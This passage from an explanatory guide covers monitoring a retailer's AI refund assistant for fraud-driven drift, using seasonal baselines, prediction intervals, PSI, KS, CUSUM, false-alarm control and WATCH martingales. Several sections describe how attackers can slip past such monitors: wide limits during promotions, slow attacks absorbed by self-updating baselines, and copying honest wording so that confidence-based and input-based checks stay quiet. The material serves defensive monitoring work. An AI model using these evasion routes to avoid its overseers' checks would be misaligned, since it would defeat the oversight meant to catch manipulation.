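Ascension Day, a Thursday, was grouped with the Sundays. A monitor using the previous Thursday as its baseline would have compared a day when the shops were closed with one when they were open. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020), a survey, also shows a weekly rhythm in face-to-face payments. According to the survey, most studies detect a shift only through a fall in a classifier's performance, which an operator can't see until labels arrive.

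Knowing the type of day helps predict ordinary traffic, but it did much less to identify whether a single payment was fraudulent. When Lucas and colleagues added it to a fraud detector's inputs, the average area under the precision-recall curve, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the detector picks out frauds, rose only from 0.199 to 0.204. The score fell in two of the five test weeks, and the researchers suspect that the gain might vanish with better inputs.

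### The same period last year

The simplest repair is to look at what happened last time. If *r* is the partner approval rate, the retailer can take this year's quiet rate and add last year's change:

expected *r* = *r*(quiet week, this year) + [*r*(promotion, last year) − *r*(quiet week, last year)].

Suppose a promotion last year raised the invented partner rate from 38% to 41%. The expected rate this year is then 40 + 3, or 43%, so the observed 45% is 2 points too high instead of 5. This calculation mainly assumes that the season and the promotion have the same effect in both years.

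The retailer has to compare years by event, because some events fall on a different date each year. In 2025, 27 November was Thanksgiving, and US shoppers spent $6.4 billion online. In 2026 it was Black Friday, and they spent $13.1 billion. Comparing the same date gives a rise of 105%, while comparing Black Friday in both years gives 11%. New events also make years harder to compare. Adobe's *U.S. Holiday Shopping Season to Hit Record $275.1 Billion Online* (2026) says that Prime Day, an October sales event, has changed the shape of the season since it began in 2021.

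Reference data also becomes outdated. *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection* (2023) argues that both honest and fraudulent payments in a French bank's data changed between 2018 and the end of 2021. Sales channels change too. Adobe's "affiliates and partners" category, which includes social media influencers, brought in 17.6% of US online revenue in the 2024 holiday season and 20.4% in 2025. Last year's total reflects last year's mix of channels, so the retailer should compare the years separately for each cohort.

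Traffic from AI services has changed fastest. Adobe counts visits by people who clicked a link in a chatbot or an AI browser. Other sources track AI agents, which browse shops themselves and sometimes buy from them. *Tracking Agentic Commerce Through Black Friday and Cyber Monday* (Levine, Edwards and Elias, 2025) measured agent traffic for HUMAN Security, which sells bot protection. *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports it for the shopping platform commercetools. *Agentic BFCM* (Forter, 2026) counts the orders that agents placed with merchants who use Forter's fraud prevention.

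| What was counted | Periods compared | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Visits through AI links (Adobe) | Cyber Monday 2025 with 2024 | +670% |
| Visits through AI links (Adobe) | Cyber Monday 2026 with 2025 | +91% |
| Agent traffic to shopping sites (Levine and colleagues) | 29 November 2025 with 21–26 November | +145% |
| Agent traffic on commercetools (Lagonsin) | Black Week 2026 with a month earlier | 4 times |
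| Orders that agents placed (Forter) | 26–30 November 2026 with the 2025 peak season | 197 times |

These figures come from companies' own networks, and most of those companies sell products for handling such traffic. Growth multiples are also unstable when the starting point is almost zero. Coin-Turk quotes a Forter figure of 115 times for the days from Thanksgiving to Sunday, against 197 times with Cyber Monday included. Agents still made well below 1% of all purchases, according to another company's data in the same article. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) points out that Adobe doesn't give AI's share of visits, so nobody can use the 91% to calculate the effect on a shop's total traffic.

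Published figures conflict even on how agent traffic changes over a single sales weekend. Emmons (2025), in *AI Pulse*, found that agent traffic to US retailers on the network of Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, spiked on Black Friday 2025 and reached its lowest point on Cyber Monday. Levine and colleagues found that it stayed high throughout the sales. Figures on purchases conflict too. In Adobe's data for Cyber Monday 2026, visits from AI services led to a purchase 72% more often than other visits. But etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) also gives figures from the analytics firm Quantum Metric for the five days before Cyber Monday, when 3.01% of AI visits led to a purchase, compared with 3.82% of all visits. A retailer can use published figures as a warning that a cohort is changing quickly, but it has to build the baseline from its own logs.

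### A seasonal model

A seasonal time-series model uses the whole history instead of one earlier week. In its simplest form,

*r*ₜ = μₜ + γₜ + εₜ,

where *r*ₜ is the approval rate in period *t*, μₜ is a slowly moving level, γₜ is a pattern that repeats every week or year, and εₜ is what remains. An analyst estimates the level and the pattern, subtracts them, and checks whether the remainder is unusually large. The model assumes that the pattern keeps its shape and size.

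Ramanan, Tahmasbi and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Drift Detection on Time-series Data*, apply this idea to data such as firewall logs, where labels rarely arrive in time. Their method removes the trend by using the changes between successive values, then fits calendar patterns, including weekends and holidays, and converts the remainder into a standardised score. On artificial data for August to October, they got scores of 0.53 and 0.65, which they interpret as drift. The experiment illustrates the method but doesn't show how reliable it is, because they give no score for a series without drift.

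Each cohort needs its own hourly pattern. On Black Friday 2026, shoppers' use of AI peaked earlier in the day than social media shopping, which peaked between 6 and 9 p.m., according to Salesforce data in KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*. If the retailer applied one pattern to both groups, it would get false alarms in both every day.

A year of logs contains 52 weeks but only one Christmas, so seasonal models learn weekly patterns better than yearly ones. If the retailer moves a promotion from May to July, the model will flag the July promotion as an anomaly and still predict one in May.

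### Adding planned events

The retailer can handle promotions that move by making them an input to the model:

*r*ₜ = μₜ + γₜ + β*E*ₜ + εₜ.

*E*ₜ is 1 during a promotion and 0 otherwise, and β is the average effect of a promotion on the approval rate. Suppose the retailer has run three comparable promotions, including last year's, and they raised the partner rate by 1, 3 and 5 points. Then β is 3 points and the expected rate is again 43%. The main assumption is that the new promotion works like the earlier ones.

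*E*ₜ could also be the size of the discount, or the model could have separate inputs for discounts and free delivery. In either case, the retailer should fix the values before the event. Suppose the model instead used the actual number of partner claims, and had learned that busy weeks have high approval rates. A flood of fraudulent claims would then raise the expected rate as well as the observed one, making the attack look like normal busy-week behaviour.

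### Comparing with customers who got no promotion

All these methods predict this week from earlier ones. Difference in differences also uses a cohort that lived through the same week without the promotion. Suppose the retailer's discount applied only in the partner shops. With the website as the comparison, the calculation is

(partner rate now − partner rate before) − (web rate now − web rate before)

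= (45% − 40%) − (20% − 20%) = 5 points.

The second bracket removes whatever affected both channels equally, such as bad weather that delayed every parcel. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the promotion the partner rate would have changed by as many points as the web rate did. The retailer can't observe this directly, but can check whether the gap between the two channels stayed near 20 points in earlier quiet weeks.

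A poor comparison group can produce a false effect. In Emmons's data, agent traffic to hotel and travel sites stayed fairly steady while retail traffic spiked and fell. An analyst who used travel sites as the comparison for a shop's Black Friday promotion would count the ordinary Black Friday rush as part of the promotion's effect.

The comparison group must also be unaffected by the promotion. The app would be a doubtful choice for the retailer, because it lost 20,000 requests in the week that the partner shops gained 20,000. Some app customers probably went to the partner shops for the discount, and those who stayed may make different claims from those who left. The website is a safer choice because it received 30,000 requests each week, although its mix of customers could still have changed.

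The subtraction can hide manipulation, because it removes harmful changes along with harmless ones when they affect both channels equally. If an engineer loosened the prompt and approvals rose by 5 points in both channels, the result would be zero, so the retailer should first check the web rate by itself. Here that rate didn't move, which argues against a change that affected every channel equally. Fraudsters attracted by the discount would also claim through the partner shops, so the 5 points include any fraud as well as the promotion's ordinary effect.

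### Counting promotions instead of requests

The retailer now has to decide whether 5 points is too much for a promotion. An analyst might start with the binomial standard error of the approval rate. For 30,000 requests with a true rate of 40%, it is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 30,000) = 0.28 points.

A rise of 5 points is about 18 times the variation expected from chance, or about 9 times if the analyst also allows for chance in the reference week, so random differences between individual requests cannot explain it.

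But this calculation treats a promotion week as a quiet week with more requests. It leaves out the differences between promotions, which depend on the goods, the discount and the customers. The only evidence about those differences comes from the three earlier promotions.

A prediction interval gives the range in which one new result should fall. For *n* past effects with an average of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*, it is

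*m* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*).

The retailer's past effects of 1, 3 and 5 points average 3, with a standard deviation of 2. Because the spread is estimated from only three promotions, the multiplier *t* for a 95% interval is 4.30, compared with 1.96 if the retailer knew the spread exactly. The result is 3 ± 9.9, or about −7 to +13 points. A partner approval rate between 33% and 53% would be compatible with the earlier promotions, and 45% is well within that range.

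The retailer has to judge one particular promotion, so it would be a mistake to use the narrower confidence interval for the average effect, which runs from about −2 to +8.

The relevant sample size is the number of comparable promotions. The table varies only the number of promotions the retailer has seen, with the average fixed at 3 points and the standard deviation at 2.

| Comparable promotions (invented case) | 95% prediction interval for a new one |
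|---|---|
| 3 | −6.9 to +12.9 points |
| 5 | −3.1 to +9.1 points |
| 10 | −1.7 to +7.7 points |
| 20 | −1.3 to +7.3 points |

More requests per promotion would hardly help. We could estimate each past effect more precisely, but most of the spread in those effects comes from real differences between promotions. Splitting the data by shop wouldn't turn three promotions in 50 shops into 150 independent cases, because in each promotion, all 50 shops shared the same discount and week.

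Adding inputs has a drawback too. If the retailer fitted a straight line relating its three effects to discount size, it would have to estimate both the line and the scatter around it from three points, and *t* would rise from 4.30 to 12.7. The line might fit past data very well and still predict badly.

The formula also assumes that the effects follow a bell curve and that the new promotion is comparable to the old ones. Three cases are too few to check the first assumption, and the second is a matter of judgement. If the rise falls inside the interval, the retailer cannot distinguish this week's partner rate from an ordinary promotion's by its size, so the result isn't evidence against manipulation.

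### Promotions without precedent

Sometimes a cohort has no comparable earlier period to use as a baseline. Meta introduced its shopping agent Muse in September 2026, and by the week of 23 to 29 November it was placing 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network. A retailer that made Muse a cohort would have had no earlier holiday to compare it with. The weeks since its launch would have been a weak substitute, because agents behave differently during sales. In 2025, Levine and colleagues found that product and search pages received 51.1% of agent activity in October and 83.3% during the holiday sales. Activity can also change after a holiday, as when Akamai reported that agent activity fell in nearly every industry after Cyber Week 2025.

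If the retailer can plan ahead, the best option is to create a comparison group by starting the promotion in a random half of its partner shops and a week later in the others. With enough shops, parallel trends are a reasonable assumption because the two halves should differ only by chance. This gives a baseline for the first week even if nobody has ever run such a promotion. Fraudsters could still choose the shops with the discount, so the measured effect would still need an explanation.

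When it is too late for that, an operator might use the promotion's first two days as the baseline for the rest. This can reveal a fraud that begins on the third day, but not one that began with the promotion. Claims may also change without any fraud as the first parcels arrive. In such a week, the retailer would learn more by having staff check a random sample of approved claims, inspecting the returned goods or asking for photographs, than by charting approval rates.

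### Baselines that contain an old attack

A baseline built from past traffic treats that traffic as normal, even if someone was manipulating the system at the time. Radware's *When Bad Bots Nearly Outnumber Human Shoppers* reports that malicious bots made up 43% of traffic to the retailers it protects during Cyber Week 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. Radware sells bot protection, and a bot visit is not a successful fraud. Even so, a holiday week with that much hostile traffic is a risky baseline for the next one.

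An undetected attack during a past promotion can badly distort a baseline built from only a few promotions. Suppose fraudsters were active in the invented promotion that raised the partner rate by 5 points, and that the rise would have been 2 points without them. The effects without fraud are then 1, 3 and 2 points, and the prediction interval runs from −3 to +7 instead of −7 to +13. The interval is wider with the fraud included because the fraud doubled the spread, and it also raised the average by a point. This week's rise of 5 points falls inside both intervals, but a rise of 10 points would count as normal only because of the earlier fraud.

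A baseline that updates itself can also absorb a slow attack. Suppose the retailer sets each week's new level at 80% of the old level plus 20% of the latest approval rate. If fraudsters raise the approval rate by 0.2 points a week, the observed rate never gets more than 1 point above the level. After 25 weeks the approval rate has risen by 5 points without any week looking unusual. The retailer can catch this by keeping a second, fixed baseline from a period it has checked, and comparing the two baselines about once a month. The current rate will also drift away from the fixed baseline for harmless reasons, so a gap is worth investigating but doesn't prove an attack.

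Most parcels from old promotions have come back by now, so the labels on those claims can help clean the past data. The retailer should remove claims since found to be false and recalculate the earlier effects. It should also wait before adding a new week to the baseline. Lucas and colleagues left seven days between their training and test data because investigators need about a week to confirm frauds. The retailer would have to wait longer, until most of its returned parcels had come back, and would still need another way to check claims that goods never arrived.

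### What wide limits let through

An accurate interval can still be too wide to reveal fraud. If this were an average promotion, the partner shops would approve 43% of requests, or 12,900 out of 30,000. The upper limit of 53% allows 15,900 approvals, so fraudsters could obtain about 3,000 refunds in the week without pushing the rate outside the expected range. They can also read the retailer's advertisements, so they know when the limits will be widest.

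It is better to remove some of the variation between promotions than to simply choose a narrower interval, which would bring back the false alarms. If the promotions differed mainly because each involved different goods, the retailer could use its order records to calculate separate rates for kettles, towels and headphones, and compare each with the same product's rate in earlier promotions. This works only for products that have been in several promotions.

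The retailer can also watch quantities that a discount is less likely to change, such as the share of refunds that go to accounts with three or more claims in a month. If that share moved by only half a percentage point in each earlier promotion, a jump of 4 points would stand out, even in a week when the approval rate is hard to predict. The retailer has to check the history of each measure before relying on it, because some promotions can change these measures too. A suitcase sale, for instance, might bring in families who buy three sizes and honestly return two.

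## Setting alarms across many cohorts

Once each cohort has a baseline, the retailer can use software to compare the cohort's daily traffic with it and alert someone when the two differ too much. A low threshold catches small changes but produces false alarms, and each cohort or measure the retailer adds produces more false alarms.

### What to monitor

The retailer can track five measures in each cohort.

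| Measure | Refund example (invented case) | When available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of claims about breakages | At once | A change in the right answers |
| Outputs | Approval rate | At once | New mistakes that cancel out |
| Confidence | Probability the model gives to its own decision | At once | Confident mistakes |
| Explanations | How much each recorded detail contributed to a decision | After extra computation | A change in the right answers |
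| Error | Approved claims that turn out to be false | Estimates at once, measurements when parcels come back | Valid claims that the assistant refused |

Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues monitor a model's confidence because a single number is easier to test than a whole image or text (*Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, 2020). They trained models on handwritten digits with one digit left out, then mixed that digit into later images and looked for a change in confidence. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv set a confidence threshold that a known share of ordinary inputs should clear, and raise an alarm when too few inputs in a recent window clear it (*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, 2022). Both methods rely on unfamiliar inputs changing the model's confidence. Fraudsters who have found a story that the assistant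 tends to approve are sending it familiar inputs, so its confidence may not change.

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) looks for changes in a model's explanations, meaning how much each input contributed to an output. It calculates these contributions with Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the inputs. In one test, two inputs became correlated while their individual distributions stayed the same. With 50,000 records from each period, tests on the separate inputs found nothing, but the same tests on the Shapley values found an overwhelming difference. Conversely, if an input changes but the model doesn't use it, an input test raises an alarm while the Shapley values stay the same. Mougan and colleagues designed the method for tables of data rather than free text, and they acknowledge that it doesn't overcome the proven limits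 on predicting a model's decline without labels.

### Three common statistics

The population stability index (PSI) compares two sets of records after sorting them into bins. If *p*ᵢ is the share of reference records in bin *i* and *q*ᵢ is the share of new ones,

PSI = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ).

The index is zero when the shares match. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) gives 0.2 as the standard industry threshold for an alarm. If the retailer treats its three channels as bins, the promotion week has a PSI of 0.30, so the change in traffic mix sets off an alarm. For the partner shops' decisions, the rise from 40% to 45% approvals gives a PSI of only 0.01. The index measures the size of a change regardless of the number of requests, so an alarm set at 0.2 would miss this 5-point rise whether the retailer had a hundred requests or a million.

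The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test suits a continuous measure such as account age. If F(z) is the share of records with a value of *z* or less, the test statistic is the largest gap between the old and new curves:

D = max over *z* of |F(z, new) − F(z, reference)|.

Suppose accounts less than a month old made 20% of partner claims in the reference week and 32% in the promotion week, and the gap is no larger at any other age cutoff. Then D is 0.12. The KS test, unlike the PSI, accounts for sample size. With 10,000 claims in one week and 30,000 in the other, any D above about 0.016 is significant at the 5% level. Large cohorts therefore produce alarms about differences too small to matter.

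CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small differences over time. If *r*ₜ is the approval rate on day *t* and *b*ₜ is the baseline, the sum is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + *r*ₜ − *b*ₜ − *k*),

and the alarm goes off when Sₜ exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* stops ordinary variation from accumulating. In a quiet week the partner shops send about 1,430 requests a day, so chance typically moves their daily approval rate by 1.3 points. Suppose the retailer sets *k* at 1 point and *h* at 5, and the true rate rises from 40% to 42%. The sum then grows by about a point a day and crosses the limit after six days on average. If days are independent, false alarms come about once in five years. A test that looked at each day separately and gave equally rare false alarms would take about 24 days to detect the same rise.

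CUSUM can also catch the slow attack that raises approvals by 0.2 points a week, but only if the baseline is fixed. With a fixed baseline of 40%, the alarm goes off by about the eighth week, when the rate has risen by 1.6 points. If the baseline updates itself, an allowance of 1 point cancels out the whole increase.

### Harmless shifts and late labels

All of these statistics can raise an alarm even when the assistant's decisions are as good as before. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, object to such alarms because they cause delays and make a model more expensive to run. They think it matters much more whether a shift is harmful or benign than whether it is a covariate shift or a label shift. In one of their examples, two groups are easy to tell apart, and the share of one falls from 70% to 30%. Any drift detector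 would flag this change, but a model that separated the groups well before the shift still does.

Experiments in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) support the objection. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues removed certain kinds of records from the training data so that their models would do badly on them, then brought those records back in later traffic. Even though the shifts were designed to harm performance, average error rose detectably in only 17% of 7,273 runs, while the share of unusually large errors rose detectably in 41%.

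The usual objection to basing alarms on measured harm is that the labels come too late. For example, a fraud ring could finish before the first parcel is overdue. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* points out that the alarm therefore usually has to depend on the inputs alone.

An operator worried about manipulation has another reason to watch inputs. In this dispute, harm means that the model makes more mistakes. If fraudsters send a retailer's assistant 2,000 false claims and it correctly refuses every one, its error rate falls and the shift counts as benign. The retailer would still want to know, because the fraudsters will probably try a different story next.

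The objection about the value of input alarms is correct, but so is the reply that waiting for labels does too much harm. It is sensible to list input alarms for someone to read once a day, and to interrupt people only for changes in approvals, refunds or measured errors.

### Ten false alarms a day

A test's level is the probability that it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Suppose the retailer monitors its 21 single-property cohorts plus 19 combinations, such as new accounts in partner shops, and tests all five measures in each of the 40 cohorts every day. That makes 200 tests a day, so it should expect 10 false alarms a day at the 5% level, or one every five days at the 0.1% level. Overlap between cohorts doesn't change these averages, but it makes false alarms cluster, with none on some days and dozens on others.

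A stricter level needs more data. If the baseline rate *p*₀ is known and the true rate is now *p*₁, the number of requests needed to detect the change is

*n* = [*a*√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *b*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

Here *a* depends on the level. For a two-sided test, which looks for both rises and falls, *a* is 1.96 at the 5% level and 3.29 at the 0.1% level. The value of *b* depends on the power, the probability of detecting a real change of this size, and is 0.84 for 80% power. The table applies the formula to a rise from 40% to 45%.

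| Level of each test (invented case) | False alarms from 200 daily tests | Requests needed | Time for a cohort with 1,000 requests a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 a day | 760 | 5 days |
| 0.1% | 1 every 5 days | 1,650 | 12 days |
| 0.025% | 1 every 20 days | 1,960 | 14 days |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of 50 roughly doubles the data needed. That is worthwhile for the partner shops as a whole, which send 1,650 requests in little more than a day, but not for a small cohort, where the retailer would wait another week while fraudsters kept collecting refunds. Smaller changes take far more data to detect. For a rise from 40% to 41%, the retailer would need about 19,000 requests at the 5% level and 41,000 at 0.1%. During a promotion the baseline is also uncertain, and extra requests don't reduce that uncertainty.

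The last row of the table uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. Dividing 5% by 200 keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to at most 5%. A more lenient approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), this is a natural criterion for monitoring many data streams at once, but it has a drawback over long periods. If nothing ever changes, every alarm is false, so the method has to keep the chance of ever raising an alarm low. It does this by increasing its thresholds over time, so a late change can take a long time to detect.

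False alarms also make people worse at responding to real ones. Singh describes alarm fatigue, in which engineers start to ignore alerts or switch them off. Suppose the retailer has one real problem a month and its alarms catch it. That real alarm would come with about 300 false ones at the 5% level, but only six at the 0.1% level. The retailer can reduce the number of alarms further by merging those from overlapping cohorts, since one incident in the partner shops may also set off the alarms for new accounts, breakages and a particular region.

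### A simulation of daily monitoring

Singh measured how often common detectors raise false alarms when they run every day, using Adult Income, a census dataset with about 30,000 usable records and 14 columns. In each simulated month, the detectors compared a fixed reference set with 30 daily batches drawn from the same data, so every alarm was false. The five detectors were the PSI, the KS test, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), least-squares density difference (LSDD) and adversarial validation. LSDD estimates the difference between two distributions directly, and adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones. In a separate experiment with batches of 200, Singh gradually raised the ages in the data by up to 5 or 20 years and counted the days on which each detector detected the change.

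| Detector | False alarm days out of 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Batches of 500 | Detection, 5-year shift | Detection, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 46% |

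The PSI is nearly useless with small batches because chance alone makes it large. With 10 bins and a big reference set, its average value when nothing has changed is roughly 9 divided by the batch size. For a batch of 50 records, that is 0.18, just below the alarm threshold of 0.2. The MMD had few false alarms, but it never detected the change in age.

The study also tested the Bonferroni correction, but those results are unreliable. Singh writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed tables show identical counts with and without it for KS, LSDD and MMD at all ten batch sizes. The corrected level is also wrong, since 5% divided by 14 is 0.36%, not 0.7%. And if the uncorrected KS test had checked 14 unrelated columns at the 5% level, it should have raised an alarm on about half of the days, but it did so on fewer than one in 30. The software may have applied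 a correction in both versions. The study is still good evidence about the PSI and batch size, but it can't show what the correction achieves.

### Checking continuously

False alarms also accumulate when an operator keeps testing a single cohort. Ackerman and colleagues simulated 100 values whose true average was zero, and tested whether the average had moved after the 20th value and after every later one. At the 5% level, these 81 tests gave at least one false alarm in about 23% of simulations. The rate would have been 98.4% if the tests had used independent samples, but they shared most of their data.

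One recommended method is the change point model, which splits the history at every possible date and looks for the split with the largest difference between before and after. The alarm threshold rises with each check, so the chance of a false alarm stays the same at every step. The method also estimates when the change began, so an investigator can compare that date with the dates of software releases and promotions.

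Designers of such methods often state the average run length, the average number of observations between false alarms. Ackerman and colleagues suggest that one false alarm every 5,000 observations may be acceptable, while one every 100 is not. At 100,000 requests a week, even one in 5,000 would give the retailer 20 false alarms a week. The retailer should convert any advertised run length into days before relying on it.

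Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence, a running estimate with a margin of error that holds at every moment at once. Their test works as follows:

1. Use labelled reference data to calculate an upper bound U on the model's normal error rate.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, such as 5 percentage points, for the largest rise that doesn't matter.
3. As new labels arrive, update a lower bound Lₜ on the average error rate since monitoring began.
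4. Raise an alarm when Lₜ > U + ε.

If the error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a chosen limit, however often the operator checks. This guarantee holds without assuming that the shift is a covariate shift or a label shift. In one experiment, the researchers distorted images of handwritten digits and set the tolerance at 10 points. Moving the digits sideways looked like the mildest distortion to people, but it was the only one that consistently and seriously reduced the model's accuracy.

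Averaging over the whole period makes this test slow to react to late changes. Suppose the assistant's error rate is 5% for 30 weeks and then jumps to 15%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the running average doesn't pass 10% for another 30 weeks. To fix this, Podkopaev and Ramdas propose starting a fresh test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of them does. This replaces the guarantee against ever raising a false alarm with a minimum average run length before a false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences (2023)* shows for a related method that the expected detection delay is shorter for more harmful changes.

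### Estimating errors before labels arrive

Amoukou and colleagues adapted the same approach for operators who have no fresh labels. They train a second model to predict the first model's errors from its inputs. These predictions are poor, so the method uses them only to sort requests by whether their estimated error is high or low. The researchers choose thresholds on old labelled data so that the first model did make a large error on most of the requests the second model flags. They then track the share of new requests that the second model flags, subtract the share of false flags seen in the old data, and raise an alarm if the remainder has grown by more than chance and a tolerance allow for.

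The guarantee against false alarms holds only if false flags are no more common than in the old data. The researchers don't claim this is always exactly true, but they found only small violations in their tests. The table compares their method with a simpler one that puts the estimated errors straight into the test from Podkopaev and Ramdas. The census data covered US states from 2014 to 2018, with a model trained in one state and used in the others.

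| Data and method | Harmful shifts detected | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial shifts, sorting by estimated error | 83% | 11% |
| Artificial shifts, average estimated error | 67% | 41% |
| Census data, sorting by estimated error | 48% | 1.9% |
| Census data, average estimated error | 1% | 19% |

On the census data, the better method had very few false alarms but missed about half of the harmful shifts. A more serious weakness for the retailer is that concept drift alone cannot change the second model's estimates, because that model uses only the inputs and was trained on old labels. If fraudsters copy honest customers' wording closely enough, their claims will get the same low error estimates as honest ones. The original test would catch this once the parcels failed to come back. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution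 Shifts (2026)* continues this work on limiting false alarms and raising correct ones sooner.

### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to avoid alarms about mild covariate shifts, react quickly to harmful changes, and indicate which kind of change has occurred.

It first scores how badly the model did on each labelled case. For the refund assistant, the score could be 1 minus the probability that the assistant gave to the right answer. It then calculates a conformal p-value, which is the share of scores at least as high as the new one:

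*p* = [number of higher scores + *u* × number of equal scores] / (*n* + 1).

Here *n* is the number of earlier cases, the count of equal scores includes the new case itself, and *u* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 19 out of 999 earlier claims scored higher than the new one and none scored the same, *p* is about 0.02. When nothing has changed, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A run of small values means the model is doing unusually badly.

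Next, the method combines the p-values into a martingale, a quantity that on average stays the same from one step to the next if nothing has changed. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against the hypothesis of no change. After each case, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + ε(*p* − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1.

A gambler who expects small p-values chooses −1. A p-value of 0.02 then multiplies the money by 1.48, and 12 such values in a row turn £1 into about £110. If nothing has changed, the chance that the gambler ever reaches £*c* is at most 1/*c*, so an alarm set at £100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely. The actual method spreads the money over several betting strategies, because nobody knows in advance which one will make money.

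Monitoring many cohorts requires relatively few extra claims, because this kind of evidence multiplies with each one. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 40 cohorts at 1%, the retailer would raise the limit for each cohort from £100 to £4,000. If the gambler's money grew by a factor of 1.48 per claim, it would reach the new limit after 22 claims instead of 12.

The third step handles mild covariate shifts by reweighting earlier cases to match the new mix of inputs, so an earlier partner claim would again count three times. Prinster and colleagues estimate the weights with a classifier that they keep training to tell old inputs from new ones. They begin reweighting only when a second martingale, based on the inputs alone, indicates that the inputs have changed, and they use the two martingales together to make a diagnosis.

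| Input-only martingale | Weighted martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No change detected |
| High | Low | Mild covariate shift, corrected by reweighting |
| High | High | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| Low | High | Concept drift |

The third diagnosis is the weakest, because both martingales can also rise when a covariate shift and concept drift happen together. For example, a promotion changes the inputs whether or not anyone is committing fraud, so false claims hidden among the new customers could look like an extreme covariate shift.

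In a test on medical spending data, the researchers introduced a benign shift after the first 500 of 3,000 cases. Over 200 runs, the ordinary martingale typically raised an unnecessary alarm, while the weighted one adapted and did not. In another test, they brightened photographs. When the brightening was slight and more than half of the images were unaltered, only the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. When the brightening was strong and 30% were unaltered, both did.

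They also measured the average number of cases between the start of concept drift and the alarm. In the first three results columns, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited to 1%. The last two columns use restarts and an average run length of 20,000.

| Dataset | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Sequential error test | WATCH with restarts | Error test with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
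| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detected changes more than three times faster than the sequential test from Podkopaev and Ramdas. With restarts, most of that advantage disappeared, and on the bicycle data there was none. The ordinary martingale was as fast as the weighted one, so reweighting reduces unnecessary alarms but doesn't speed up detection. The comparison with the sequential test is also imperfect, because a martingale responds to any change in the pattern of scores, while the sequential test responds only to a rise in errors.

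WATCH needs a label for every case it scores, so the retailer would have to add the weeks that parcels spend in the post to any delay in the table. The input-only martingale, however, could run immediately. The method also assumes that the estimated weights are right and that cases are independent once the shift is accounted for. Fraudsters who share a successful story break the independence assumption, which would be a reason for an alarm, but honest customers whose parcels were all on the same damaged lorry break it too.

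The fifth version of the paper added a condition that earlier versions had wrongly left out. Under this condition, a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues state that their practical method already satisfies this condition under its other assumptions, so the experiments remain valid. They leave tests on large general-purpose models and AI agents to future work.

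### Why no alarm identifies intent

A bad batch of kettles and a group of fraudsters who copy honest complaints can produce the same rise in claims. If the fraudsters match the wording of honest complaints closely enough, PSI, the KS test, CUSUM and every measure based on confidence or explanations give the same results in both cases.

Labels would separate these two cases, because the fraudsters would be returning working kettles. But labels show only that a claim was wrong. If a partner shop had mistakenly told its customers that they could return anything for any reason, many of them would also return working kettles, and WATCH or an error test would raise the same alarm.

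None of these tests identifies intent. Bar-Shalom and colleagues aim to detect both innocent and malicious changes, and say they don't try to determine which type a change is. The retailer's alarm messages should therefore give the cohort, the measure, the size of the change, its estimated start and the baseline used, but leave the cause blank so that nobody closes a case because the software labelled it "drift".

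## Checking whether the model or its software changed

The alarm about the partner shops showed the retailer roughly when approvals rose and by how much. The assistant is the best place to start looking for the cause, because engineers can test it within hours, whereas returned parcels take weeks to arrive.

### Comparing the records

An investigator first compares what was running before and after the estimated start of the change. For a language model, that includes:

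- the exact version of the model and the company that runs it
- the full prompt, including the descriptions of any tools
- settings such as reasoning effort and temperature (how much chance goes into choosing each word)
- the documents that the assistant can look up
- anything it remembers from earlier conversations
- the rules that route requests to one server or another.

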